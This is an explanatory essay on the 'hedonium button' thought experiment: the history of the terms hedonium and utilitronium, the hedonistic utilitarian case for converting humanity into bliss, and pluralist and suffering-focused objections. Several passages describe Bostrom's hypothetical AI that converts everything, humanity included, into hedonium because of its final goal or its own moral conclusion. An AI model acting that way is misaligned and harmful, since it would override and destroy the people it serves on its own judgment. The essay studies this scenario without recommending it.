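# Would it be right to turn humanity into uniform bliss? The hedonium button and what it shows about value

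## The button and the words used to describe it

The hedonium button is a thought experiment in ethics that asks whether anyone should press a button that would turn the whole human race into hedonium. Philosophers and AI researchers use this word for an imaginary material, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure possible.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, described one such button in February 2019. At a party a few nights earlier, another guest had said they would press a magic button that turned every human being into "homogenous goop optimized for happiness". The guest's scenario took place after the Singularity, an imagined period in which machines more intelligent than people drive very rapid technological change. Shlegeris answered that people should not press such buttons. He had argued that they should a few years before, and the guest wanted to know what had changed.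 His reasons ranged from the value of cooperating with other people to doubts about what consciousness is.

The guest's sentence needs more detail before anyone can argue about it properly. In this report, the button works on every living human being, including whoever presses it, permanently and with one press. The presser knows that it works, so the hedonium really does feel pleasure, and more of it than any other arrangement of the same matter would. That is a large assumption, and presumably the story includes the Singularity to account for it.

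The guest did not say what would happen to humanity if nobody pressed the button. This matters because a person who would never convert a thriving civilisation might well convert one that faced endless torture. The hard case is when the alternative is a good future. The guest also did not mention converting any matter besides people. Eight billion human bodies weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, a tiny fraction of the mass of the Earth and a far smaller fraction of the mass of the galaxies that writers on hedonium usually have in mind.

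### What one press combines

The button does five things at once, and someone who refuses to press may object to only one of them.

Pressing the button leaves nothing but pleasure. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that makes hedonium as efficiently as possible. The AI leaves out any mental faculty that pleasure does not require, including memory, sensory perception and language. Nobody in the converted world knows anything, loves anyone or accomplishes anything.

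It also makes every experience alike. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this vocabulary developed, describes hedonium as a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness, "in a constant state of supreme bliss". This sameness could occur without the absence of everything except pleasure, and vice versa, though people tend to confuse the two. A world could contain only pleasures but many kinds of them, such as the taste of a peach and the relief of a warm bath. A billion exact copies of one rich human life would make a uniform world that also contained friendships and discoveries.

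The button would act on people without their consent, and the phrase "turn into" leaves unclear whether it would kill them or transform them. Bostrom thought they would die. Simulating existing human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so "a likely consequence is that we all die", in a passage that the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) quotes and discusses in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. The philosopher David Pearce, who wants biotechnology to abolish suffering, is less certain that dying is the right description. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce (2019) grants that the idea appeals to almost no one, partly because the bliss intuitively "wouldn't be me". But he wonders whether an enduring self is a coherent notion, and he observes that people rarely complain of losing their sense of identity during orgasm. The comparison is limited,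 because people still have their memories and plans after an orgasm.

The decision also rests with one person, which is a separate matter from consent. A majority could vote to convert everyone without the minority's consent, or the entire species could agree and appoint one person to press the button. Finally, nobody can undo the press. Even if the recipe for pleasure is right, the moral theory behind it could be wrong, and no one would be left to notice the mistake.

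Changing one feature of the button at a time can show which feature a person objects to. If the button converted only volunteers, no one person would decide for everyone else, and no one would be converted without consent. The volunteers would still become uniform, feel only pleasure and be unable to return. Someone who would let them go ahead, but would not press the original button, may have no objection to hedonium itself. A button that restored everyone after a year would remove only the finality. It would be a poor trial run, though, because people returning from hedonium without memory would have nothing to report.

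Another variant converts only lifeless matter. Pearce suggests that most people would shrug if somebody turned an anonymous rock on the far side of the moon into bliss. Nobody dies and nobody's life changes, so consent is hardly an issue. One person may still make the decision alone, and the rock is gone for good, but people are still there to learn from the result and to stop converting more matter. The remaining question is whether adding some uniform pleasure to the universe makes it any better.

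The philosopher Patrick Grim devised a button that still imposes an outcome on everyone but changes what that outcome is. It would turn everyone into brains in vats "living the best possible lives imaginable". *A different kind of a 'Brain in a Vat' thought experiment* (Janus, 2016), a philosophy forum post, describes the button as Grim presented it in his lectures. Each person gets the life they would pick, such as one with a perfect love affair or a Nobel Prize, along with simulated memories of the effort that earned it. The experiences therefore differ between people, and they feel like love, work and discovery. People survive, in a sense, but one person has still decided for all of them, and they have no way out.

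Grim's vats also add a complication that hedonium lacks, because the people in them hold many false beliefs. In this they resemble the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a person a lifetime of simulated experiences and lets them choose whether to plug in. According to Janus, Grim claimed that any utilitarian would have to press the button. That claim is too strong. A reply in the same thread pointed out that some utilitarians count satisfied preferences instead of pleasure, and that most people would prefer not to abandon the life and the people they love. Janus answered that the vat would supply those same people in a more perfect form. But it would supply only likenesses of them, and a convincing likeness of a woman's son would not satisfy her preference that her son be well.

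### Pleasure, sums and right acts

The usual argument for pressing the button begins with hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. A hedonist thinks that a friendship is worth having only for the enjoyment it brings and the misery it prevents. Philosophers call this view ethical hedonism, to distinguish it from psychological hedonism, the claim that only pleasure and pain move people to act. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* points out, Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of modern utilitarianism, asserted both in the first two sentences of his best-known book. Only ethical hedonism bears on the button, because even if people care about many things besides pleasure, an ethical hedonist can still hold that none of them matters in itself.

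Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is, which affects what hedonium would have to be like. On phenomenal accounts, pleasure depends on how an experience feels, so a very simple mind might have a great deal of it. On attitudinal accounts, pleasure involves an attitude towards something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred Feldman holds that a sensation is a pleasure only if the person who has it is pleased to be having it. Chris Heathwood requires that the person believe they have the sensation and want to have it. Hedonium that met Heathwood's conditions would need beliefs and desires, which the word "goop" does not suggest.

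Value pluralism is the view that several different things are good in themselves, such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship, beauty and autonomy. A pluralist may think it good to know how stars form even if the knowledge never gives anyone any enjoyment. Pummer (2017), writing about what is good for individuals, notes that most pluralists count pleasure among these goods but disagree with hedonists about whether it is the only one. The typical pluralist who objects to hedonium therefore agrees that it contains something good, but objects to what the conversion leaves out or destroys.

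Neither hedonism nor pluralism gives anyone an instruction. Hedonistic total utilitarianism, which many writers call classical utilitarianism, does. In Bostrom's wording, which Häggström quotes, an act is right if and only if "no other action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering". To apply the rule, take each being who would ever exist if a person did a certain act, subtract the suffering in that being's life from the pleasure in it, and add up the results:

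total = (p₁ − s₁) + (p₂ − s₂) + (p₃ − s₃) + …

Here p is the pleasure and s the suffering in each life. The right act is the one with the largest total, or any of those tied for largest. The total does not depend on whose pleasure it is or on whether the beings exist yet. If a new being with a balance of 60 units takes the place of a person whose remaining years would have a balance of 50, the total rises by 10, and the change is an improvement under the theory so long as nobody else is affected. Philosophers call this exchange replacement, and the button does it to everyone at once.

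Many moral theories deny that the act with the best result is always right. They distinguish axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better, from a theory of what people may do. Suppose that a surgeon kills one healthy patient and uses the organs to save five others. Someone can call this the better outcome, because four more people are alive than would have been, and still think that the surgeon acted wrongly. In the same way, a person can believe that a world of hedonium would be better than this one and still refuse to create it. Another person may refuse because they think it would be worse. Since their reasons differ, an argument that changes one person's mind may not change the other's.

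### Orgasmium, utilitronium, hedonium

Three words name roughly the same substance. Orgasmium has the earliest dated use, although it is unclear who coined it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the founder of LessWrong, used it in *In Praise of Boredom*, an essay about the human need for novelty. He wrote that aliens with no fear of a simple and repetitive life might "just collapse themselves into orgasmium" (Yudkowsky, 2009). He did not explain the word, which suggests that some of his readers already knew it. The essay first appeared on 18 January 2009, according to MinibearRex (2013), a LessWrong user who reposted it. One commenter saw no reason not to become orgasmium, at least once utilitarians had finished their other duties, such as preventing suffering elsewhere.

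The word utilitronium was in use by the following year. The edit history at LessWrong (2010) shows that a contributor named PeerInfinity created a wiki entry for it on 7 June 2010, noting that Wikipedia had nothing on the subject but that some comments on LessWrong mentioned the concept. So PeerInfinity probably did not invent it either. The word was modelled on computronium, an older term for matter that does as much computing as possible. Utilitronium is matter that maximises some measure of utility, and the measure can be anything. For a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, utilitronium is paperclips.

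The breadth of "utilitronium" soon caused confusion. For a time the wiki redirected "orgasmium" to its page on utilitronium. In a January 2011 discussion there, preserved on LessWrong, one editor objected that utilitronium serves its maker's goals and need not be sentient, whereas orgasmium has to feel something. The objection is a good one, and orgasmium got its own entry, which editors later renamed "Hedonium". Many writers still use "utilitronium" in the narrower sense. Pearce uses it for more or less uniform matter and energy "optimised for raw bliss", and describes a "utilitronium shockwave" that self-copying space probes would spread across the galaxies at close to the speed of light.

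The entry *Utilitronium* on the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, adds that for more complex values "no homogeneous organization of matter will have optimal utility". If so, nothing would count as utilitronium for a pluralist. The entry gives no argument for this claim, and whether it is true depends on what the pluralist values. A pluralist who values knowledge and friendship but not variety might be content with endless copies of a single excellent community.

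The researcher Carl Shulman proposed the word "hedonium" on 24 March 2012 in a blog post titled *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* Shulman (2012) used it for computronium that yields the most pleasure per unit of energy, and paired it with "dolorium", which yields the most pain. He took the names from "hedonistic" and "dolorous". The *Hedonium* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, credits him with introducing the term.

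Two years later Bostrom used the word in *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. He defined hedonium as matter "organized in a configuration that is optimal for the generation of pleasurable experience", without tying it to energy as Shulman had. Both men had in mind computers running digital minds in states of euphoria. Someone who thinks computers can't feel anything will deny that this hedonium would contain any pleasure, but might accept that hedonium made of living tissue could. The guest's "goop" could be made of either.

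In Bostrom's book, an AI makes the hedonium. In one passage it does so because its final goal is hedonism, and in another because its goal is to do whatever is morally right and hedonistic utilitarianism turns out to be true. The guest at the party, by contrast, was ready to press the button personally.

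## The case for pressing

The argument for pressing the button has five premises:

1. Pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and pain is the only thing bad in itself.
2. The value of an outcome is the sum of all the pleasure in it minus all the pain.
3. It makes no difference whose pleasure or pain it is.
4. The matter and energy that go into human lives would yield far more pleasure as hedonium.
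5. The right act is the one with the best outcome.

If all five are true, pressing is right, provided that the presser has no better option.

Suppose Ana and Ben are the only people left. The rest of Ana's life would contain 70 units of pleasure and 20 of pain, and the rest of Ben's would contain 40 of pleasure and 30 of pain. If the same matter and energy were turned into hedonium, they would yield 1,000 units of pleasure and no pain.

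Ben is writing a history of their town, and he and Ana are close friends. A hedonist doesn't count the book or the friendship separately, because the figures already include any enjoyment they bring. Adding up pleasure and pain gives 50 for Ana and 10 for Ben, a total of 60, while hedonium scores 1,000. If conversion kills Ana and Ben, neither will enjoy any of the 1,000, so hedonium is better only if it doesn't matter whose pleasure it is. The figure of 1,000 also depends on the claim that hedonium produces pleasure more efficiently than people do. The calculation shows only that hedonium would be the better outcome. The conclusion that Ana should press also requires the premise that the right act is the one with the best outcome.

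Ana could be a hedonist and still refuse if she cared only about her own pleasure, because she would get 50 units by refusing and none by pressing. A pluralist, however, might have to press. Suppose the pluralist thinks the book and the friendship are worth 500 units in themselves and adds this to the pleasure. Refusing then scores 560, still less than the 1,000 for pressing. To avoid this result, a pluralist must deny that enough pleasure can always make up for the loss of other goods, or must value those goods much more highly.

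The condition about better options matters because the button converts only people, and a hedonistic utilitarian might find people more valuable as makers of hedonium than as hedonium. If Ana and Ben would otherwise build a machine that turned a mountain into a billion units of pleasure, pressing would be a disaster by the utilitarian's own standard. The argument works best if people would never make much hedonium, or if machines would keep making it after people were gone.

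### Why hedonium would hold more pleasure

The thought experiment stipulates that hedonium beats human lives, and Shulman's 2012 post gives a reason to think it might do so in reality too. Living things produce pleasure and pain at a much lower density than technology could eventually achieve. Shulman argued that very efficient computers could run copies of animal nervous systems on much less energy, and that programmers could then strip those copies down to the features that produce the most pleasure. If a civilisation used a noticeable share of a galaxy's resources for this, the pleasure and pain of all human and animal life would be a negligible part of the total.

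Shulman also pointed out that the Sun gives off vastly more energy than life on Earth uses. That matters for a plan to convert the solar system, but not for the party guest's button, which would convert only people.

Some rough figures make the claim about density believable even without better computers. A human body runs on about 100 watts, of which the brain uses about 20. Suppose a person spends two hours of each day really enjoying life. A device that put all 100 watts into the same kind of brain activity, 24 hours a day, would produce 5 × 12 = 60 times as much pleasure, without making any moment more pleasant than a good moment is now. It would have to sustain that activity without a heart or a liver, which is one reason writers on hedonium usually imagine computers.

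Bostrom listed other ways his imaginary AI might save computation. Besides memory, perception and language, it might leave out executive function, the abilities people use to plan and to control their impulses. It might simulate minds coarsely, skipping the lower-level workings of neurons. It might keep the results of common calculations in a lookup table instead of working them out again. It might also let many minds share most of their machinery.

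Each shortcut is safe only if the AI has the right definition of pleasure. If a feeling consists in carrying out a calculation, an AI that fetches the stored answer may skip the feeling. As with exact copies, it is unclear whether minds that share machinery have many pleasures or one. In his post, Shulman also allowed that pleasure might involve conscious reflection and connections to memory and decision-making. If it does, hedonium needs some of the faculties that Bostrom's AI throws away, and the savings are smaller.

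Shulman's main concern was how pleasure compares with pain. He used H for the pleasure that hedonium yields per joule of energy, and D for the pain that dolorium, its opposite, yields per joule. A hedonistic utilitarian could then estimate the value of colonising the galaxy like this:

net pleasure = (energy spent on hedonium × H) − (energy spent on dolorium × D)

The energies are expected amounts, since nobody knows what a future civilisation will do. Suppose it spends three units of energy on hedonium and one on dolorium. If H and D are both 1, the result is 3 − 1 = 2, and colonisation is good. If D is 4 instead, the result is 3 − 4 = −1, and an empty galaxy would have been better.

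Shulman's default guess was that H equals D, because pleasure and pain seem to need similar mental equipment. He granted that the worst pains people know may be stronger than the best pleasures, but attributed this to evolution. An animal loses far more chances to reproduce by dying than it gains by mating once, so the pain of a deadly injury is stronger than the pleasure of an orgasm. Someone designing hedonium would have no such reason to limit pleasure.

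The writer Gwern objected in the comments that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so there may also be more ways to suffer than to feel good. Gwern added that pain is easy to cause by stimulating nerves, while pleasure is hard to induce. The reply was that evolution wired animals this way because damage is easy to detect at a particular spot on the body, and that artificial minds need not be wired the same way. This answers the point about nerves fairly well, and it also removes the link between pain and bodily damage that the point about deadly states depends on. But it gives little positive reason to think that H and D are exactly equal.

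Even if Gwern is right, the case for pressing the button still holds, because pressing it makes no dolorium. H only has to exceed the pleasure per joule of a human life. The value of D matters much more to someone deciding whether to encourage a civilisation that makes hedonium. Another commenter suggested that factions who wanted hedonium would attract rivals who threatened to make dolorium unless their demands were met.

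The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) replied to Shulman. His main objection was that nobody has explained what a unit of pleasure or pain would be, and this applies to every sum in the argument for pressing. Knutsson also noted that Shulman had left out the cost of designing and building the hardware. Machines for producing pain might be cheaper to build than machines for producing pleasure, even if they used energy no more efficiently.

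Knutsson also pointed out that the largest sum of pleasure, which a hedonistic utilitarian wants, may not come from the most intense pleasure. If mild pleasures took fewer resources per unit of pleasure, an AI would make an enormous number of those, and hedonium might feel more like a warm bath than like ecstasy.

### Reasons to think that only pleasure is good

Hedonism is probably the premise most people would reject first, but a comparison gives it some support. A universe of rocks that nobody ever saw seems worthless, while a universe with one happy creature seems to have some value. This suggests that nothing matters unless somebody is conscious. But friendship and knowledge also require conscious beings, so a pluralist can accept this too.

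The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette gives a more ambitious argument in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* (2023). She thinks that people can observe basic moral facts in their own experience. A scientist listing every quality of human experience would, after the colours, sounds and smells, be left with two that can only be described as good and bad. According to Rawlette, people get the idea of something being good or bad in itself from these feelings. A creature that had never felt pleasure or pain might still pursue some things and avoid others, but it would not know what it is for anything to justify the pursuit. She concludes that "good in itself" means having this felt quality, and that only experiences can be good in themselves because only they can have it.

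Part of the appeal is that the observation seems so secure. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' 2022 podcast interview *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things* gives the example of a woman looking at a painting. She may be wrong about its real colours or its value as art, but she can hardly be wrong about the pleasure she is feeling. Philosophers call this kind of knowledge direct acquaintance. If she knows that her pleasure is good in the same way that she knows what red looks like, then hedonism has a foundation that other theories of value lack.

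The philosopher G. E. Moore raised a well-known objection to definitions of goodness. "Is pleasure good?" sounds like a real question, while "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not, so "good" and "pleasant" seem to differ in meaning. Rawlette answers that "good" has several meanings. A torturer's enjoyment can be terrible overall because of the character that produces it, even though it feels as good as the enjoyment of someone nursing an injured bird. But she argues that it would make no sense to call pleasant feelings bad in themselves in every way.

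She may be right about that, but it shows only that pleasure is good in some way, which most pluralists already believe. Hedonism also requires that nothing else is good in itself. By Rawlette's definition, a person who says that understanding the stars is good in itself has misused the words, like someone who describes a married bachelor. But the claim sounds like an opinion that might be true or false.

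Rawlette's evidence about pain has a similar limit. It suggests that pain has a felt badness that moves people, but it gives no reason to think that nothing else is bad. Morphine and certain brain operations can leave patients feeling a pain without being bothered by it, which suggests that the badness of pain is a separate feeling from the stabbing or burning. Rawlette also describes how the surgeon Paul Brand made gloves and socks with sensors for leprosy patients who could not feel injuries to their hands and feet. The sensors warned the patients when they were harming themselves, but the patients carried on. Brand then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, and the patients switched it off. Rawlette concludes that a warning has to feel bad before people will reliably act on it.

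### Feeling good and being good

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith attacks the appeal to direct acquaintance in *Against Meta-Ethical Hedonism* (2022). He grants that people know very directly that pleasure feels good, but he treats whether pleasure is good, so that someone has a reason to bring it about, as a separate question. He imagines a nihilist, someone who thinks that nothing is good or bad, who agrees that pleasure feels good and isn't mistaken about what pleasure is like.

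Some philosophers think that goodness is something over and above the natural world. If they are right, a person who feels pleasure is aware of the pleasure but not of its goodness. Carlsmith points out that if eating bricks were good instead, people would have the same feelings and opinions as they do now. Rawlette avoids this problem by defining goodness as the felt quality itself. But then her argument rests on that definition, which nobody can check by feeling pleasure.

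Carlsmith illustrates this with a story similar to the button case. Phoebe, a physicist who may be about to win a Nobel Prize, has signed a notarised statement forbidding anyone to put her in an experience machine. Her neighbour Allan, a convinced hedonist, drugs her and puts her in one because she will have more pleasure there. Wendell, who lives across the street and can see through walls, feels strongly both that Allan has done wrong and that the pleasure of a hot bath is good.

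A hedonist who wants Wendell to keep his belief about the bath but give up his belief about Phoebe can't just point out that Wendell feels the pleasure directly. Wendell would also have to accept that "good" means "pleasant", and he is no more directly acquainted with that claim than with the wrongness of the kidnapping. Carlsmith's objection means that hedonists, like everyone else, have to weigh some convictions against others. He does not claim to have refuted hedonism. He thinks there are other interesting arguments for it, and he agrees that people's convictions about pleasure are unusually strong.

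People also learn very little from introspection about what to do with pleasure. They may learn that pleasure is never objectionable in itself and is often worth wanting. But the argument for pressing depends on the much stronger claims that more pleasure is always better than less, and that no experience without pleasure is worth having for its own sake. Neither claim is part of what pleasure feels like. Two people could enjoy the same bath equally, and one might conclude that the universe should contain as many such baths as possible while the other thought one a day was enough. The hedonist could insist that the second bather was missing something, but would need evidence beyond the feeling both bathers had.

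Hedonism's simplicity is a weak reason to prefer it here. A simple theory is easier for everyone to agree on, which appeals to people who already believe that one morality is correct for everybody. People who doubt this have no reason to give up their convictions about love or freedom for a simpler theory.

Rawlette told 80,000 Hours that if her theory has a flaw, it probably concerns love. She feels drawn to the idea that truly caring for another person has a value beyond the pleasure it gives either of them. She suspects that this is only a strong preference, because she can't see how anyone could know about such a value. But if Carlsmith is right that people have no special access to the goodness of pleasure either, this is a poor reason to count pleasure and leave out love.

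In *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, Neil Sinhababu gives a different argument for hedonism. He starts from the idea that good things are those that should please every possible being with moral feelings. He argues that these feelings are like perceptions and should be accurate. The only natural kind of accuracy that could hold for every possible being is resemblance, as when a portrait looks like its sitter. Hope is a pleasant feeling, so it resembles pleasure. He concludes that everyone should hope for pleasure, and that pleasure is therefore goodness.

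This argument does not depend on Rawlette's definition, so it escapes Carlsmith's objection to her. But its claim about resemblance is hard to accept. A thermometer can accurately show that a room is hot without being anything like heat, and a mother's hope that her son will recover might be accurate in a similar way. Sinhababu would answer that no other standard applies to every possible being. That helps only if morality must be universal in this strong sense, which many opponents of hedonism would deny.

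### From everyone's pleasure to the right act

Even if hedonism is true, Ana has no reason to give up her own pleasure unless other beings' pleasure matters too. Rawlette gives three reasons to think it matters equally. When people are in pain, it seems to them that anyone who can help should do so. The feeling also contains no reference to the person who ought to act. Finally, she doubts that there is any self apart from a web of connected experiences, beliefs and desires. If there isn't, the links between a woman's life today and her life next year seem to be the wrong kind to give her a special reason to pursue her own future pleasures.

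Her point about personal identity is the most persuasive of these, since it does not depend on reading a moral message into a feeling. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, also defend impartiality against egoism, and they discuss whether evolution undermines egoism more than it undermines universal benevolence. Natural selection would favour animals that put themselves first whether or not they had good reason to, so people's strong sense that their own pleasure matters most is weak evidence that it does. None of this shows that anyone should create new beings to give them pleasure, let alone kill existing ones to make room.

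The case for pressing must still show that the act with the best outcome is the right act. In *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*, Rosenqvist (2020) states the utilitarian rule so that it also explains why an act is right. The right act is right because no alternative has a higher total, not because the total is a reliable sign of some other virtue in the act.

Sinhababu supports this kind of thinking with a familiar puzzle about a runaway trolley. Pushing one bystander into its path would save five people on the track, but most people say that pushing is wrong. Sinhababu imagines someone who knows only that they are one of the six. That person should hope for the push, because their chance of dying is 1 in 6 if it happens and 5 in 6 if it doesn't.

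The same reasoning does not transfer easily to the button. In the trolley case, the same six people exist whatever the agent does, but the minds in hedonium would exist only if somebody pressed. It is therefore unclear whose hopes should count. Most people who already exist would probably hope that nobody presses. Including the possible minds could reverse the verdict, but that requires asking what someone who might never exist would hope for.

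In ordinary life, hedonistic utilitarians have good reasons not to kill people to raise total happiness. Rawlette notes that people predict consequences badly, need to rely on one another, and would abandon long projects if zealous utilitarians kept interfering. She therefore recommends general rules such as never taking an innocent life, with exceptions for extreme cases, for example when one death will almost certainly save 10,000 people.

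These reasons do not apply to the button, because the presser knows exactly what will happen, and afterwards nobody is left who needs to trust anyone or plan anything. But a real person who felt sure of holding such a button would almost certainly be deluded or deceived, and by Rawlette's rules should not press it.

### Imagining hedonium from the inside

Many people reject the button because the result sounds horrible. Rosenqvist argues that people who object to utilitarianism often imagine the wrong case without noticing, and that their reactions then give no reason to reject the theory. It is easy to make this mistake about the button, since someone who hears the word "goop" may picture grey jelly covering a city. Hedonium might look like that to an observer, but no human observers would remain after the button was pressed.

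Carlsmith, who is not a hedonist, has tried to describe what hedonium would be like from the inside. He writes that it would be "something of sublimity and energy and boundlessness", and "roaring with life and laughter and victory and love". He thinks it is foolish to scorn pleasure of that kind.

Imagining the experience from the inside changes some people's reactions more than others'. Rawlette told 80,000 Hours that machines feeling pleasure day and night at first seem "morally repugnant" to her, though she allows that they might be good even if human beings could never like the idea. Her host, Rob Wiblin, was delighted when he pictured the best experience of his life and then a server farm producing a million times as much pleasure. He admitted that the thought was easier to enjoy if the machine could talk about how wonderful it felt.

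That admission suggests that people can also wrongly imagine hedonium in ways that make it more appealing. Wiblin's machine talks, but Bostrom's AI would leave out language. Carlsmith's description has the same problem, because victory seems to require a memory of the struggle and love seems to require some idea of another person. A mind without either might feel intense pleasure, but it could hardly feel victory or love. If Knutsson is right that the largest total of pleasure might come from mild pleasures, such a mind might not feel anything sublime either.

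Pearce asks whether anyone feeling bliss far more intense than an orgasm would want it to stop, and probably nobody would. But hedonium as Bostrom describes it can't want anything, so the fact that it wouldn't object proves little. A person on heroin may not want the feeling to stop either, and few people conclude that everyone should take heroin. The question is more useful as a reply to those who fear losing themselves. Even so, Pearce says that the prospect of hedonium can motivate only "a rare kind of hyper-systematiser" who likes its simplicity.

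### Pressing to end suffering

Someone can want to press the button without caring about the bliss. Suffering-focused views prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness, and the strictest of them, negative utilitarianism, counts only suffering. For a negative utilitarian, Ana and Ben's 50 units of pain are a reason to press, and their 110 units of pleasure are no reason to refuse. The hedonium's 1,000 units of pleasure don't count either. A negative utilitarian therefore has no preference between hedonium and an empty world, since neither contains suffering.

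The table scores three possible futures for Ana and Ben. The middle row shows a moderate suffering-focused view, which counts a unit of pain ten times as much as a unit of pleasure.

| What counts | Ana and Ben live on | Empty world | Hedonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and pain equally | 60 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Pain ten times as much | −390 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Only pain | −50 | 0 | 0 |

Moderate and strict views both favour pressing here, but only someone with the moderate view would be disappointed if the button left nothing behind. Shulman suspected that people give pain extra weight partly because they have never felt pleasures as strong as those of hedonium, and would give it less if they had known both extremes. In its *reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*, the Center for Reducing Suffering grants for the sake of argument that the best pleasures and the worst pains could be equally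 intense, but argues that it would not follow that they matter equally. That seems correct, since a feeling's intensity and its importance are separate questions. But Shulman's suspicion is still a reason to be careful about weights based on ordinary human experience.

Negative utilitarians have no reason to press if nobody would suffer anyway. Pearce describes them as believing that their duties end once suffering has gone, so they would not object to a painless civilisation after the Singularity. But if that civilisation's future held a single headache and no other suffering, and pressing would prevent it, strict negative utilitarians would have to press, however happy everyone else was. They would otherwise be indifferent between hedonium and an empty world, but they would prefer the empty world if there was any chance that the hedonium would malfunction and start to suffer.

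The guest's button has a further drawback for negative utilitarians, because it converts only human beings. Wild animals would go on starving and eating one another, and as Pearce points out, only humans or their successors could ever end this. A negative utilitarian might therefore refuse to press the button, so that humanity remains to end the animals' suffering.

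## The case that the converted world would be worse

Many people would refuse to press the button for reasons that have nothing to do with wild animals. They believe that a world of hedonium would be worse than the world it replaced, even with far more pleasure in it. This view is usually defended by value pluralists, who need to show that something besides pleasure is good in itself. As Ana and Ben's case showed, that is not enough, so pluralists also need to explain why a huge amount of pleasure can't make up for the loss of everything else. They have found it much easier to argue that other goods exist than to say how much those goods matter compared with pleasure.

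### The joy of discovery without the discovery

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky (2007) recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible, but he wouldn't take them. Stock replied that they would be so much more fun that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this might happen, so he said he would make sure never to take one.

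People who think only happiness matters often point out that most human choices aim at it. Yudkowsky answers that a consequence can matter without being the whole reason for an act. A writer with a headache may take ibuprofen to stop the pain, but may care more about finishing the article. To prove that happiness is the only value, someone would have to show that no other consequence ever matters. This is a good reply to psychological hedonism, but it poses no problem for an ethical hedonist such as Rawlette.

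Yudkowsky thinks the things he values require both an experience and something real that the experience is about, such as someone's enjoyment of a real discovery. He would not value a screensaver that drew beautiful pictures nobody ever saw. He would also be disturbed if people fell in love with "mindless wallpaper" in holodecks, the simulated rooms of *Star Trek*, even if they never found out. And he cares whether people reach a good future by their own efforts or because a more powerful agent has quietly arranged it for them.

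All this describes what Yudkowsky values, and he presents it that way. A hedonist can accept that he has these values and deny that they show anything about what is good. One reader of the essay replied that if Yudkowsky values discovery, valuing it must make him happy. But this makes "happiness" mean whatever a person ultimately wants. Refusing the pill would then also be a way of pursuing happiness, so the claim would give no reason to create hedonium.

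The essay also leaves open how much joy is worth without a discovery behind it. Yudkowsky writes that his intuition requires both "to grant full value", so joy alone might still have partial value. If it does, enough hedonium could be worth more than humanity.

In his 2009 essay *Value Is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future could lose nearly all its value by losing just one of the things people care about. His main example was a mind that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom. Another was a mind that wanted to feel as if it had made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but didn't care whether it really had. Hedonium, as Bostrom describes it, wouldn't include even the illusion of a lover or a friend.

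These examples show that some losses seem very large, but not why the rest of the value should disappear as well. One possible explanation, which Yudkowsky does not spell out, is that the values of different goods multiply instead of adding up. Ana and Ben have 60 units of pleasure, and the pluralist valued their book and friendship at another 500. Adding gives them 560, against 1,000 for hedonium. Multiplying gives them 60 × 500 = 30,000, while hedonium, which has no books or friendships, gets 1,000 × 0 = 0.

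That would settle the matter, but it has other implications that are hard to accept. Dolorium also contains no books or friendships, so its score would be −1,000 × 0 = 0, and a world of pure agony would not be bad. A newborn baby's contentment would be worthless too. A pluralist could say that pain is bad by itself while pleasure is good only when combined with other things, but that is a further claim that needs its own argument.

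### Pleasure outside a life

The 2022 EA Forum essay *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* argues against hedonium by claiming that pleasure loses most of its appeal once it no longer belongs to anybody's life. This differs from the argument that other goods outweigh pleasure.

At present, only creatures that live through time feel pleasure. People remember, make plans and change their minds, and anyone who wants to add pleasure to the world has to make such a creature's life go better. Total pleasure is therefore a good guide to how many happy lives there are. Technology could make it possible to add pleasure without adding happy lives. The author imagines simulating a man's mind as he is about to propose to his girlfriend and then hears her say yes, and running this on a loop. This would probably take much less computation than simulating the whole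 relationship again each time.

Letting simulated people interact might also waste computing power. The author gives the example of the online game *World of Warcraft*, which slows down when many players gather in one place, because each player's computer needs to know what all the others are doing. If 100 simulated people keep track of one another, there are 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs to simulate, and with 1,000 people there are 499,500. A designer might get more pleasure for the same money from isolated Robinson Crusoes who only have to think about rocks and trees. The cheapest pleasure might be that of one excitable butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold, repeated endlessly. The author would prefer a mildly satisfied Socrates to an astronomical number of these butterflies.

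The author doubts that pleasure requires a life, and thinks hedonists would still face the problem if it did. A hedonist might argue that only conscious beings can feel pleasure, and that nothing can be conscious without beliefs, plans and a sense of its own past. The author compares this to an economist who believes gross domestic product is what fundamentally matters, and defends this by insisting that GDP always rises and falls with welfare. If the economist would stop caring about GDP in a world where it did not rise and fall with welfare, then welfare was what mattered all along. In the same way, a hedonist who would not want endless butterflies if they were possible already values something besides pleasure.

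The hedonist could instead change the theory so that pleasure counts only as part of something like a human life. The author agrees that this avoids the objection. But there would have to be a reason why pleasure needs a life around it, and any such reason would suggest that lives contain something of value besides pleasure. The change might also exclude the pleasures of some animals, which few utilitarians would accept.

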